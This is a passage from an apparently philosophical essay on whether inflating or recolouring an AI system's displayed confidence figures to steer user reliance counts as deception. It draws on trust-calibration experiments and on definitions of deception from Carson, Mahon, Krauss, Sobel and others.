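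A belief-neutral shift changes reliance while perceived accuracy stays the same. The log-odds formula does not allow for such a shift, because any change in the displayed figure changes perceived accuracy unless w is zero. The figure would have to affect reliance in some other way. Suppose the interface prints figures of 90% or more in green, and a busy user habitually accepts green answers. The user considers answers marked 89% and 90% equally reliable, but raising the figure from 89% to 90% turns it green, so the user accepts an answer they would otherwise have checked.

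Even this example may involve a change in belief, because users might reasonably take green to mean that the makers of the system consider the answer safe to accept. The colour would then raise perceived accuracy. To show that reliance shifted without a change in belief, an experiment would have to measure how likely people think each particular answer is to be right, and find that this stayed the same to within a small margin while reliance changed. None of the experiments described so far does this.

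The experiments by Zonca and colleagues come closest. One of their advisers was as accurate as the participant but stated confidence 20 points higher on average. People gave more weight to advisers with higher average confidence, even after allowing for accuracy. The researchers estimated that in the first experiment, a 20-point difference in average confidence raised the weight by roughly 6 percentage points. Yet at the end of the session with the more confident adviser, those participants did not rate its accuracy significantly above their own. People also gave more weight to more confident advisers in the second experiment, where they knew each adviser's accuracy.

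So confidence can apparently influence people beyond what they believe about an adviser's overall record, but their beliefs about particular answers may still have changed. A participant might know that an adviser is right 45% of the time but think, on seeing it report 90%, that this answer is probably correct. The researchers did not ask participants how accurate they thought each answer was. The first experiment had 46 participants, so a small difference in the overall ratings could also have gone undetected.

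### What users learn from results

Feedback lets users revise how they read the figures. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) treats an AI's expressions of confidence as one more cue that people can learn to use. In Li and Steyvers' model, the user compares each result with what they expected, v. The prediction error is 1 − v when the AI is right and −v when it is wrong. The user then changes baseline trust, b, by a fraction of this error, and sensitivity to the figures, w, by a fraction of the error multiplied by logit(c). A confident mistake therefore lowers both baseline trust and sensitivity to high figures. In the group with the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials.

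An overshooting shift wears off under this rule. The user who reads 93% as 86% finds that only 80% of such answers are right, so the average prediction error is −6 points. If the user learns equally from right and wrong answers, they gradually come to read 93% as 80%. The user who is 85% sure of their own answer then stops deferring. If the drift comes entirely from b, the designer would have to show 96% to get that user to defer again, and 98% after another round of learning. The fall in b also lowers how the user reads every other figure. After the first round, the user would read an honest 70% as 54%, down from 64%.

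With a correcting shift, by contrast, the user reads 88% as 80%, and 80% of the answers are right, so on average the results match the user's expectations and give no reason to change that reading. But feedback on honest figures would have made the shift unnecessary, because a user who began by reading 80% as 73% would have seen the system do better than expected and revised their reading upwards. The shift prevents that revision, so the user keeps reading 88% as 80% and carries the habit to the next system, whose figures may be honest. A user who has already learned from honest figures to read 88% as 88% will overrate the painting system by 8 points as soon as the designer introduces the shift.

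A belief-neutral shift doesn't give users a mistaken belief about accuracy that feedback could correct, so it lasts as long as they keep the habit of accepting green answers without checking them. If green answers are better than the user's own judgement, the user gets better results by keeping the habit. If the designer lets many weaker answers turn green, green answers will be wrong more often, and a user who pays attention will start checking them again.

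People don't learn exactly as the rule with equal learning rates predicts. Li and Steyvers found that people with the overconfident AI lowered their baseline trust more readily after a wrong answer than they raised it after a right one, while their sensitivity to the figure showed the opposite pattern. With unequal rates, a user's reading could settle above or below the true frequency. In the first experiment by Zonca and colleagues, people saw the correct answer after each of 54 trials with each adviser, but they scaled down overconfident advisers' figures less than half as much as they should have. An overshooting shift might therefore last a long time among users who also have their own opinions to consider.

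Nizri and colleagues, who tested a correcting shift, also showed participants what happened after each of 20 forecasts or loans. When outcomes were unrelated to the predictions, participants' decisions followed the figures less closely, so participants were evidently noticing the results. Trust ratings did not change significantly between the first scenario and the last. The researchers did not compare decisions between those scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether the correction became less useful with practice.

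### One figure for many readers

A designer who shows everyone the same adjusted figure will correct some users and mislead others. In the table below, the system is right 80% of the time. The sceptical user in the last row is the one from the designer's defence:

| User | b | w | Reads 80% as | Reads 88% as | Reads 93% as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes figures at face value | 0 | 1 | 80% | 88% | 93% |
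| Average newcomer in Li and Steyvers' experiment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| User in the worked example | 0 | 0.7 | 73% | 80% | 86% |
| Sceptical user | −0.27 | 0.64 | 65% | 73% | 80% |

Showing 93% gives the sceptical user an accurate view of the system but makes the other three overrate it by 6 to 13 points. Showing 88% gives the user in the worked example an accurate view, makes the sceptic underrate the system, and misleads the other two by 8 points each. Only the honest figure is right for the person who takes figures at face value. Fitting the shift to the average user doesn't solve this, because the average can be accurate while some users overrate the system and others underrate it.

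Real users probably differ widely. Li and Steyvers put the standard deviation of the starting values at 0.56 for b and 1.8 for w, so the average w of 0.69 is a poor guide to any one person's w. Zonca and colleagues found that the third of participants who used advice best gained an average of 13 percentage points in accuracy from it, while the third who used it worst gained 0 to 2 points from most advisers. Nizri and colleagues applied one correction to everybody, based on an estimate for American respondents in an international survey. They acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest fitting the correction to the task or population.

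Xu and Dean also consider fitting the figure to each decision-maker. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, an algorithm can learn how a person responds from past interactions, even if it made only truthful recommendations in them. A designer could therefore show honest figures for a while, estimate each user's b and w, and then begin to adjust, so that users would see different figures for the same answer. In another of their examples, a judge is more lenient towards women. To get the same decision, 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a man and a woman who are equally suitable for release before trial, the algorithm has to recommend 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman.

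The method works only if people keep responding in the same way. Xu and Dean also analyse a decision-maker who knows about the steering, whose aims differ from the algorithm's objective, and who responds strategically. In equilibrium, the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the ideal decision, and the decision-maker chooses within it. Such a user who saw 93% on the screen would learn little more than that the system's estimate was in the upper part of the scale.

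## Definitions that require a false belief

A user who sees "Baroque, 93%" may form beliefs about the painting, the system's reliability, and the number itself. Some of these beliefs can be false while others are true, so we can't apply a definition that requires a false belief until we say which belief we mean. The definitions also differ on what the deceiver must know, whether the false belief must be new, and how the deceiver must produce it.

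### Changes to the traditional definition

The traditional definition of deception requires the deceiver to know or believe that the belief they cause is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson thinks this is too strict. Suppose Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. Michael seems to have deceived her, although he never thought the bridge was unsafe. A looser definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Carson, requires only that deceivers intentionally cause a false belief that they do not hold themselves.

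The bridge case resembles that of an uncalibrated model. A designer who raises a confidence figure from 80% to 93% without checking how often such answers are right has no view on whether 93% is too high. If 93% is too high and users believe it, the designer has deceived them on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one. Carson's definition seems better here, since otherwise designers could avoid deceiving anyone by choosing not to test their models.

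But Carson's condition fits badly with advice about probabilities. A designer who is 80% sure that a painting is Baroque arguably does not believe outright that it is. If the advice persuades a user and the painting is Renaissance, the designer has caused a false belief without sharing it, which comes close to meeting Carson's condition. The same would be true if the screen had shown the unadjusted 80%, and it is true of any sincere forecaster who persuades someone and turns out to be wrong. *A Definition of Deceiving* (Mahon, 2007) keeps the stricter condition that the deceiver must know or truly believe that the belief is false.

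Another amendment covers false beliefs that the victim already has. In a 1977 article, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception when someone keeps a false belief that they would have given up if the deceiver had not acted. This could apply even to the correcting shift, which keeps users from learning through feedback to read honest figures correctly. If a user thinks that confidence figures in general run high, the shift has preserved a belief that honest figures might have corrected, even though the user is not wrong about this particular system.

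Mahon also requires that the deceiver bring about the evidence that the false belief rests on. Andrew does not deceive Ben if he makes him believe there are vampires in England by operating on Ben's brain, drugging him, or getting him to read somebody else's book about vampires. But if Andrew writes the book himself to convince Ben, and succeeds, he has deceived him.

A designer who computes 93% and puts it on the screen resembles the Andrew who wrote the book himself. A designer who buys an overconfident model because its inflated figures will make users more compliant has the same motive and the same effect on users, but resembles the Andrew who hands over another person's book. The condition therefore treats the two designers differently, which is odd because it is hard to believe that whether users are deceived depends on which company's software inflated the number.

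### Keeping someone from a true belief

Chisholm and Feehan define deception more broadly, to include making someone lose a true belief or preventing someone from acquiring one. They call this negative deception. Examples include distracting a forgetful person so that a memory disappears for good, and hiding part of a newspaper so that someone doesn't learn of a distant earthquake. They add that people can deceive by omission, and even unintentionally. Their definition therefore doesn't require the victim to hold a false belief.

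Mahon replies that negative deception is not deception, because it leaves people ignorant rather than mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships, but on Mahon's view it does not thereby deceive them.

Other philosophers accept a wider concept of deception that doesn't require a false belief. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, count weakening or blocking a true belief as possible effects of deception, though they treat false belief as the standard case. Lynch, in *Deception and the Nature of Truth*, gives the example of a shell game in which the con man's hand movements confuse the player, who loses track of the penny and guesses. Lynch thinks the con man has deceived the player, even though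 the player has no false belief about where the penny is.

All three shifts keep the user from learning the model estimate, so all three could count as negative deception. But that category seems too broad, because it could also include a screen with no confidence figure, if the designer left the figure out to keep users from seeing it. *The morality of deception* defends a principled distinction between positively misleading someone and merely not revealing what one knows, though it allows that silence sometimes deceives.

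On that distinction, the painting case seems worse than silence, because the screen replaces the model's estimate with a different number rather than omitting it. Mahon's reply therefore helps the designer only with users who do not take 93% to be the model's own figure.

### Settling on a false answer

In *Inquiry and deception*, a recent paper for the journal *Analysis*, Brian Haas and Yasha Sapir give a new account of the victim's error. They argue that victims of deception settle on a false answer to a question. This explains why sceptical people are harder to deceive, since they are slower to stop inquiring. They also point out that it sounds wrong to describe someone as both inquiring into a question and deceived about it. For instance, it would be odd to say, "Anna is still trying to find out who painted the picture, but someone has deceived her about who painted it."

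On this proposal, whether a user has been deceived depends on which questions they have settled. A user who accepts "Baroque" and moves to the next painting has probably settled the question of the first painting's period. A user who is 70% sure and intends to look it up has not, even if the displayed figure has affected them. Few users will have asked where the figure came from. Many may still be deceived about its origin if they can settle that question just by taking an answer for granted, but most are not if settling it requires some inquiry.

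The proposal is also relevant to the belief-neutral shift, because a user who accepts a green answer without checking it has stopped inquiring, even though perceived accuracy is unchanged. If the answer is wrong, the user may have accepted a falsehood that checking would have exposed. Whether this is deception still depends on what the designer intended or knew.

### Four beliefs the figure might cause

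An adjusted figure could give the user at least four beliefs that might be false:

| What the user might believe | Correcting shift (80% → 88%) | Overshooting shift (80% → 93%) | Belief-neutral shift (89% → 90%, in green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | True for 80 in 100 answers | True for 80 in 100 answers | True for 89 in 100 answers |
| The AI's chance of being right is what the figure suggests to the user | True (80%) | False (86%) | Unchanged by the shift |
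| The model itself estimated the displayed figure | False | False | False by one point |
| The designer chose the figure to inform and not to steer | Partly true | False | False |

Users' belief that the answer is right is weak support for the charge that the designer deceived them. In the example of 100 disagreements, 4 users gave up a correct answer because of the higher figure, and they may now have a false belief about a painting. But the designer did not want them to be wrong and had no way of knowing which of the system's answers were wrong. The designer thought each answer was probably right, so under the traditional definition the designer made a mistake in those 4 cases but did not deceive the users.

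The belief about the AI's chance of being right separates the shifts more clearly. The user who was 85% sure of "Renaissance" defers to the displayed 93% only because they overrate the system. The plan works through this error, so the designer can't call it a side effect. If too much confidence can count as a false belief, the overshooting shift meets the traditional definition, even though it improves the user's decision. An overshooting shift that lowers the figure has the same problem.

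If this is the belief that matters, the designer's defence holds for the correcting and belief-neutral shifts, with one exception. A user who stops checking green answers may keep overrating the system because they miss mistakes that checks would have shown. Under the amendment about persisting beliefs, a designer who used the colour to prevent those checks might be deceiving the user, even if the colour did not change how accurate the user thinks the system is.

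The strongest reply to the defence is that the user may still hold two false beliefs about the figure itself. Even after a correcting shift, they may think that the model computed 88% and that nobody chose the number for its effect on them. Both beliefs could be false even if every user made the best possible decision.

With a correcting shift, the designer wants to change what the user does by making the user better informed. A user who believes that the designer chose 88% to inform them is therefore right about part of the purpose, but wrong to think it was the whole purpose. With the overshooting shift, the same belief is clearly false, because the designer wants the user to overrate the system.

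### True beliefs produced by falsehoods

A false statement can lead someone to the truth. Augustine's *On Lying* describes a man who knows that robbers are waiting on a certain road and wants to protect a friend who distrusts him. He tells the friend that there are no robbers, expecting the friend to conclude that there are. The friend takes another road and is safe.

The designer treats the sceptical user in much the same way, showing 93% so that the user will believe the true figure of 80%. In both cases the speaker expects the listener to discount the claim, and so says something false to make the listener believe something true.

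Augustine pairs this with the case of a man who truthfully warns a distrustful friend about the robbers, hoping that the friend will disbelieve him and walk into them. Similarly, a designer who knows that a user will read 80% as 73% could show an accurate 80% so that the user underrates the system and rejects a good answer. An accurate display therefore doesn't rule out deception by the designer.

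Augustine does not decide which man lied. If lying means willingly saying something false, the protective man lied. If it means speaking with the will to deceive, the treacherous man did. If it requires both, neither lied, and if any will towards falsity is enough, both did. Augustine has no such doubt about the morality of the two acts, and thinks the protective man may even have done good. He also suggests that one can avoid lying on any of these definitions by saying what one knows to be true and wanting the listener to believe exactly that. A designer meets that standard by showing 80% and explaining what it means, but not by showing 93% to convey 80%.

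The friend is right about the robbers but wrong about the man. He thinks the man is trying to fool him into taking the dangerous road, when the man is trying to keep him off it. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, agrees with Chisholm and Feehan that the man has not lied, because he does not try to make his friend trust what he says. Simpson thinks the man does deceive his friend, by pretending to want that trust. The deception works only if the friend notices the apparent attempt to win his trust but not the pretence.

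Lynch sorts out such cases in general by treating deception as always about some particular matter. Suppose you wrongly believe that Guinevere hates you, so someone writes you a love letter in her name. You come to believe that she loves you, which is true. The writer has deceived you about who wrote the letter, but not about her feelings. Similarly, a designer who uses a correcting shift might give a user the truth about the system's reliability while deceiving them about where the number came from. The linguist Dariusz Galasiński holds that inducing a true belief by a falsehood can still be deception, a view that the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol discusses. On Lynch's account, this requires no exception to the rule about false belief, provided the victim is mistaken about some other matter.

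Simpson's analysis of lying shows how the beliefs in the painting case can be related. A liar usually aims to mislead someone about the world by first misleading them about what the liar believes. In the same way, an overshooting shift could lead the user to overrate the system because they wrongly think the model estimated 93%. With a correcting shift, a false belief about the model's estimate would lead the user to a true belief about the model's reliability. Simpson also considers a listener who thinks a liar is sincere but mistaken, and counts the lie as a partial success. The sceptical user may be in this position, thinking the model did estimate 93% but is overconfident.

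The distrustful friend has thought about the man's honesty and reached a conclusion, but the user may discount every percentage out of habit, without wondering whether anyone chose this one.

### Do users have a view about where the figure came from?

One argument that users have a belief about what a confidence figure depends on is that the figure would not influence them otherwise. A thermometer reading affects what we wear only because we take it to depend on the temperature. Similarly, a user who becomes more confident in an answer after seeing 93% must think that the number depends on something relevant.

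But the user doesn't have to think the figure is the model's own estimate. They need only assume that answers with higher figures are more often right. The function that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted keeps the figures in order, so that assumption remains true if it was true of the original estimates. A user could therefore respond sensibly to 93% without any false belief about where it came from. The same researchers also tried showing a constant figure with every painting. Anyone who took that figure to reflect how hard a particular painting was did have a false belief, however good the advice was overall.

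An explicit label such as "The model is 93% confident" strengthens the argument, because a user who understands and accepts it believes that the model is 93% confident, without any further thought about software. A user might take a bare "93%" or a coloured bar for a recommendation, a score or the model's estimate. The same adjustment could therefore deceive more people under one label than under another.

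Asking users directly would help, but a badly worded question could create the belief it was meant to measure. If asked "Did the model calculate this number?", most people would probably say yes, including some who had never considered the matter. A better survey would first ask users to explain the number in their own words, and would let them answer that they had no idea where it came from. It could also tell some of them about the adjustment afterwards and ask whether this contradicted something they had believed. Surprise alone would not show that they had held a false belief, since people can be surprised by a fact on a subject they have never thought about. Li, Yang and colleagues found that few users recognised an inflated AI as overconfident, but this doesn't establish a false belief about the adjustment either, because someone can think a system well calibrated without having any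 view on whether a designer altered its figures.

Until someone collects that evidence, it is reasonable to expect that a clearly labelled figure will give many users a false belief about the model's estimate and leave others with no belief about it. If deception requires a false belief, the designer may have deceived only some of the people who saw the same screen. The others do not know about the adjustment, which Chisholm and Feehan could call negative deception and Mahon would not call deception.

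In English law, claimants in deceit need not prove that they believed the false representation, according to a Supreme Court judgment summarised in the Law Gazette's *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc*. They must show that the defendant made a materially false representation, intended it to induce them to act, and did induce them to act to their detriment. A user with no settled belief about the source of the 93% might therefore satisfy the inducement requirement, but would find it hard to show detriment if the figure led them to make better decisions.

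### Intended or merely foreseen

Even if users do believe that the model estimated 93%, the designer may say that the aim was only to get more people to follow good advice. The designer would have been just as satisfied if more people had followed it without forming any belief about the model's estimate.

Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, allow for unintentional deception. In *Unintentional deception still deceives*, Hardman (2023) responds to a critic who thinks that deception in medicine must involve intention. Hardman concedes that his original definition was too broad but refuses to narrow it by requiring intention. On views like these, it would not matter whether the designer wanted users to be mistaken. But these views also count people who give wrong information in good faith as deceivers.

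For those who do require intention, one test is whether the plan needs the false belief to succeed. An overshooting shift works only if users overrate the system, so a designer who deliberately plans one intends that error. The method of Vodrahalli and colleagues does not account for perceived accuracy, so a designer who uses it might not know whether the resulting shift is correcting or overshooting. That designer could cause many false beliefs about the system without intending any.

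The plan less clearly depends on users having a false belief about the model's estimate. The adjustment might fail if users knew about it, since they could allow for it, but that shows only that they must lack a true belief. Simpson treats hidden intentions as necessary for successful intentional deception, which doesn't make them sufficient. The designer can say that the plan required users to be unaware of the adjustment but didn't require them to be wrong about the estimate.

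The designer's choice of label could show whether adjusting the figure is honest. Suppose the designer could replace "model confidence" with "suggested weight", which makes no claim about what the model computed. A designer who keeps "model confidence" because people will follow it more readily is relying on users to mistake the number for the model's own, so the false belief is part of the intended means. If the designer would willingly change the label, the false belief looks more like a foreseen side effect.

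Foreseeing the effect may still be enough to make the deception intentional. Someone who runs a noisy machine at night, knowing it will wake the neighbours, can hardly claim to have woken them by accident. Haas draws on the philosophy of action in *Intentional Deception without the Intent to Deceive* to argue against the view that lying requires an intention to deceive. A similar distinction between what people intend and what they do intentionally would weaken the designer's excuse. A designer who knows most users will take 93% for the model's estimate, and could prevent this with a different label, has at least chosen to let them believe it.

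### Does the reply cover too much?

If a false belief about the designer's purpose is enough for deception, many ordinary designs count as deceptive. Shoppers may assume that a supermarket puts milk at the back for convenience, when the manager wants them to walk past the other shelves. People who see an answer in large type may assume that the designer wanted it to be legible. Anyone who steers people without announcing it can benefit from such assumptions, but calling everyone who does so a deceiver would remove the distinction between deception and other covert influence.

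It is also hard to attribute the false belief about purpose to the adjustment. Users who assume that confidence figures are meant to inform them probably assumed so before they opened the program, and would assume the same whether the screen showed 80% or 93%. The designer has made that general assumption false in this case without causing it, much as someone who moves your car makes your belief about its location false. This isn't enough to meet Mahon's condition, which requires the deceiver to supply the evidence on which the victim acquires or keeps the belief.

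Unlike the false belief about the designer's purpose, the false belief about the model's estimate depends on evidence that the designer supplied. Users think the model estimated 93% for this painting only because the screen showed 93%, and the designer knew that the model had not estimated this. Calling the labelled figure deceptive doesn't commit us to calling large type or supermarket shelves deceptive, because neither presents a figure as a model's estimate. A reply to the defence would therefore be stronger if it relied on the false belief about the estimate rather than the one about the designer's purpose.

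Some philosophers would narrow the concept further. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, discusses Cohen's proposal that someone can manipulate a person by intentionally causing a false belief without deceiving them. Cohen defines deception in terms of communication, whereas Fallis defends a definition based on evidence. A number labeled "model confidence" seems to be both a communication and evidence, so it could plausibly count as deceptive under either definition. It is harder to say whether larger type would count under either one.

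Even so, the reply is much weaker against the belief-neutral shift. People generally understand percentages on a screen as approximate, and a program that rounds to the nearest ten would show 90% for an estimate of 89% without deceiving anybody. A user who sees 90% and thinks the model estimated about 90% is right. Any false belief here has to concern the green colour. The user might take green to mean that the answer has passed some safety test, when the designer has raised the figure to 90% to save them from checking. A user who takes green to mean only that the figure is at least 90%, and accepts such answers out of habit, might be mistaken only about one percentage point.

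The objection that the false belief is too trivial to matter is stronger in that case than in the others. A user who learned that the model had estimated 89% would probably not care, but many would care that it had estimated 80% when the screen showed 93%, even if the higher figure had helped them. Fehige and Wessels argue that most people want, for its own sake, not to have false beliefs about most things, and that frustrating this desire harms them even when nothing else goes wrong. On their view, a user who makes the right choice about the painting is still harmed by being wrong about the number.

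## When a degree of confidence counts as false

The overshooting shift leaves a user thinking that "Baroque" has an 86% chance of being right, when the system is right about 80% of such paintings. This is a false belief if the user thinks that about 86 of every 100 answers like this one are right. But many users probably never think about frequencies and just become fairly confident that this painting is Baroque. If it is Baroque, they are not mistaken about it. If it is Renaissance, they have put too much confidence in a falsehood, but so has someone whose credence is exactly 80%.

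If a credence counts as a belief only above some threshold, such as 90%, then raising someone's credence in a wrong answer from 73% to 86% could never deceive them, while raising it from 89% to 91% could. Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, objects similarly to the usual rule that liars must believe what they say is false. Krauss compares the rule to defining theft as taking property worth at least $100, when there is no good reason to exclude taking $40.

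### Damage to a credence

Krauss's alternative is based on the accuracy of credences, meaning how close they are to 1 for a truth or to 0 for a falsehood. A listener suffers what Krauss calls epistemic damage if trusting the speaker makes the listener's credence less accurate. Speakers often don't know the truth for certain, so Krauss uses the speaker's own credence to calculate how much damage the speaker should expect. On this account, people lie only if they expect that trusting them would make a listener's credence in what they said less accurate.

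In Krauss's main example, a speaker who is 51% sure of something asserts it to a listener who is at 50%, expecting the listener to move to 80%. The speaker thinks the statement is more likely true than false, but expects the listener to end up 29 points from the right credence instead of 1. The function g from Vodrahalli and colleagues can have a similar effect when it displays an estimate of 55% as 77%. A user who starts at 50% and takes the figure at face value goes from 5 points too low to 22 points too high.

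Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, objects that Krauss's requirement separates cases that belong together. When a speaker denies something they are certain is true, the requirement implies that they haven't lied if the listener is already certain it is false, because the denial can't make the listener's credence any less accurate. If the listener is only 90% certain it is false, the same denial can be a lie. Benton also describes a speaker and a listener who are both 80% sure of something. The speaker sincerely asserts it, expecting the listener to become slightly surer. By the speaker's own estimate, this makes the listener less accurate, so Krauss's explanation of why liars are to blame also applies to someone who is trying to tell the truth.

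The case of the listener who is already certain is only a minor problem for an accuracy-based account of deception, because deceiving requires an effect on the listener, and the denial may have none. The case of the sincere speaker is more serious. A program that prints "Baroque" without a figure whenever its confidence is 80% might make many users more than 80% confident, yet few people would call the program's designer a deceiver. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020), in *Lying, more or less*, accept Benton's counterexamples but agree with Krauss that speakers are to blame if they expect to leave listeners further from the truth. They call this intentional misleading if the speaker means to deceive, and partial truth-telling otherwise. So a loss of accuracy must be connected in some way to the speaker's aims to count as deception.

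Krauss also discusses a case that resembles the correcting shift. A speaker is 60% sure of a claim and knows the listener is 90% sure of it. The speaker says the claim is false, expecting this to lower the listener's confidence to about 60%. Krauss thinks most people wouldn't call this a lie, since the speaker is trying to make the listener more accurate.

The comparison works for a bare "88%" that users read as 80%. It fails if the screen shows "model confidence: 88%", because Krauss's requirement applies to the statement itself, and this statement is about the model. The designer knows it is false and expects trusting users to believe it. In *Lying and certainty*, Marsili (2018) similarly distinguishes lies told by people who are only partly sure from assertions that express a degree of belief.

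### Scoring the painting example

A scoring rule measures how inaccurate a credence is. The simplest is squared error, also called the Brier rule. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the user's credence in it is q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the error that remains even with the best possible credence. In the painting case it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The term (q − p)² is the extra error from misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when q equals p.

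The logarithmic rule is a common alternative. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence that the user gave to whatever turned out to be true, so it is very harsh on people who are nearly certain of a falsehood. The table applies both rules to the user with b = 0 and w = 0.7, using unrounded readings:

| Displayed figure | User reads it as | Extra squared error | Extra logarithmic penalty |
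|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 73% | 0.0056 | 0.0150 |
| 88% (correcting) | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 93% (overshooting) | 86% | 0.0035 | 0.0132 |
| 94% (overshooting further) | 87% | 0.0053 | 0.0208 |

Under both rules, the honest figure leaves this user with a less accurate credence than a display of 93% does. At 94%, the altered figure still scores slightly better on squared error, but the honest one scores better on the logarithmic rule. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, leave open which rule is correct, because both give the same results for their examples. A designer who wanted to show that a 94% display misleads less than an honest one would have to choose between the rules.

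These are averages over many paintings, and the results for single paintings differ. On the 80 paintings in 100 where the system is right, a user with a credence of 86% is closer to the truth than one with a credence of 80%, and their squared error is lower by about 0.020 per painting. On the other 20, it is higher by about 0.099 per painting. The overshooting shift therefore makes the user more accurate about four paintings in five, but less accurate on average.

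If we judged each painting separately, even honest forecasters would count as misleading people whenever they turned out to be wrong. The expected score avoids this problem by comparing the user's credence with the best credence available at the time. We can therefore fault the 93% display even when the painting turns out to be Baroque.

### Signals that mislead

Fallis and Lewis defend a broad view of deception that they take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. On this view, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and this benefits the sender. Skyrms wanted a theory that covered insects and even bacteria, which can't intend anything, so he used the sender's benefit rather than intention to explain why the misleading signal is no accident.

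Skyrms counted a signal as misleading if it raised the probability of anything false. Fallis and Lewis give a shell game as a counterexample. A ball is under one of three cups, and you turn one over and find nothing. Your probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from a third to a half, although one of them is also empty. You have learned something without being misled. Fallis and Lewis conclude that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole.

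They also reject Skyrms's condition that the sender must benefit at the receiver's expense, since people often deceive others for their own good. If they are right, the designer can't answer the charge of deception by showing that users made better decisions.

But on this account, whether 93% misleads a user depends on what the user believed before seeing it. Someone who expected the system to be right half the time started with an extra squared error of 0.09, and every figure in the table improves on that, so 93% would inform them. Vodrahalli and colleagues told their participants that the advice was right about 80% of the time. Seeing 93% would mislead a participant who believed this and interpreted figures as the user in our example does, because their estimate would move from an accurate 80% to 86%.

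Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses a baseline that doesn't depend on what the receiver thought beforehand. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have led to beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the beliefs after the deceptive message must be a mixture of the beliefs that the better message would have produced and some beliefs that give the truth no chance at all. When there are only two possibilities, this means that the deceptive message gives the truth a lower probability. (Sobel treats harm to the receiver's decisions separately, as "damage".)

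On this definition, a user who ignores every figure can't be deceived, because no other message would have changed their mind. Revealing part of the truth can be deceptive if the designer could have revealed all of it, even if users end up better informed than they were before.

### A sender who is also unsure

Sobel's basic model assumes that the sender knows the truth, but the painting system has only an 80% estimate. If we applied the definition directly, almost any figure would be deceptive, and even a perfectly calibrated display would deceive its users on every painting. When the painting is Baroque, 99% would have brought the user closer to the truth than 80%, 88% or 93%. When it is Renaissance, a much lower figure would have been better.

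Sobel suggests judging statements based on imprecise information against what the sender observed. For statements about probability, he proposes treating the probabilities themselves as the facts that a message describes. If a forecaster has expert information that puts the chance of rain at 95% but reports 5%, Sobel would want to call the report a lie, though he admits that this may be hard to prove.

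We can apply this advice to the painting case in at least two ways, which give different results for the correcting shift. We might ask how far the user's credence in "Baroque" is from the sender's own credence of 80%. Then both the honest figure and 93% deceive the user in our example, because the designer could have shown 88%, which would have led the user to a credence of 80%. Or we might ask what the user believes about the model's estimate. Then only the honest figure avoids deceiving a user who trusts the label, since 88% and 93% both misreport the estimate.

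Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, build on Sobel's work with a sender who has only a noisy signal of the truth. They give the sender two separate costs. The lying cost grows with the square of the gap between the message and what the shared language prescribes. The deception cost grows with the square of the gap between what the receiver concludes and what the sender expects to be true. If we apply these measures to the painting case and leave out the weights, the deception gap is the (q − p)² from the scoring formula:

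| Displayed figure | Lying gap | Deception gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 88% | 0.0064 | 0 |
| 93% | 0.0169 | 0.0035 |

Because of how the user in our example reads figures, no number can score zero on both. Bertomeu and Cheynel find a similar conflict in their model, where the sender ends up either untruthful or deceptive. Their conflict arises from imperfect language, with a receiver who interprets messages rationally, whereas ours arises because the user misreads percentages.

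### Is the honest figure deceptive?

The honest 80% misleads this user more than 93% does, which is uncomfortable. I think we can still keep both the accuracy test and the assumption that giving an honest number is innocent, even though a test that rates the truth as worse than an exaggeration seems wrong.

The score measures how far the user is from the right credence, but it doesn't reflect the designer's reason for choosing the figure. A designer who shows 80% because the model computed 80% would show it however users read it, so the user's error plays no part in the choice. A designer who chooses 93% to get the user to defer is relying on the user's error. This makes 93% deceptive, even though it misleads the user less than the honest figure of 80%.

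A designer who keeps the honest figure because users misread it is no longer innocent, and resembles Augustine's treacherous man, who tells the truth hoping that his friend will disbelieve it. A designer who knows about the misreading and does nothing is harder to judge. That may be carelessness rather than deception, particularly if a short explanation would fix the problem. If the screen added "about 80 of every 100 answers like this are right" and users understood it, they would have accurate beliefs about both the system and the model's estimate. Sobel's baseline would then count against the correcting shift as well, because the designer had a better message available.

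Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but his formal definition leaves out the sender's reasons. It is therefore better for identifying misleading messages than for identifying deceivers.

The philosopher Vladimir Krstić links the error to the display without requiring an intention to mislead. On his functional analysis, a person engages in deception if and only if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, which includes making someone's degree of confidence less accurate. A behaviour's function is, roughly, the past effect that explains why it has persisted. For example, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to enlarge their pupils because it made them more attractive. On one explanation, it worked by giving a false impression of sexual arousal. Krstić counts this as deception even though the women didn't know it worked that way.

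Self-deception is one reason to drop intention from accounts of deception. Krstić (2025) points out in *Deception and Self-Deception* that you can't intentionally deceive yourself if you know your own plans. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Krstić also moves away from accounts based on signals because some deceivers don't send one.

The functional analysis is useful for figures that nobody chose with users' beliefs in mind. Suppose a company tests dozens of displays and keeps whichever leads to the most correct decisions. If showing 93% gives the best results because it makes users overrate the system, the figure's function is to mislead, even if nobody at the company knows how it produces those results. A figure of 88% that did best because users read it correctly would have the function of informing them.

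The case is less clear when a figure is selected both because it corrects some users and because it misleads others. The analysis also needs a history of selection. A designer who picks 93% before any testing may intend to mislead, but the display hasn't yet been kept because of any effect it had.

### Accuracy about the system or about the painting

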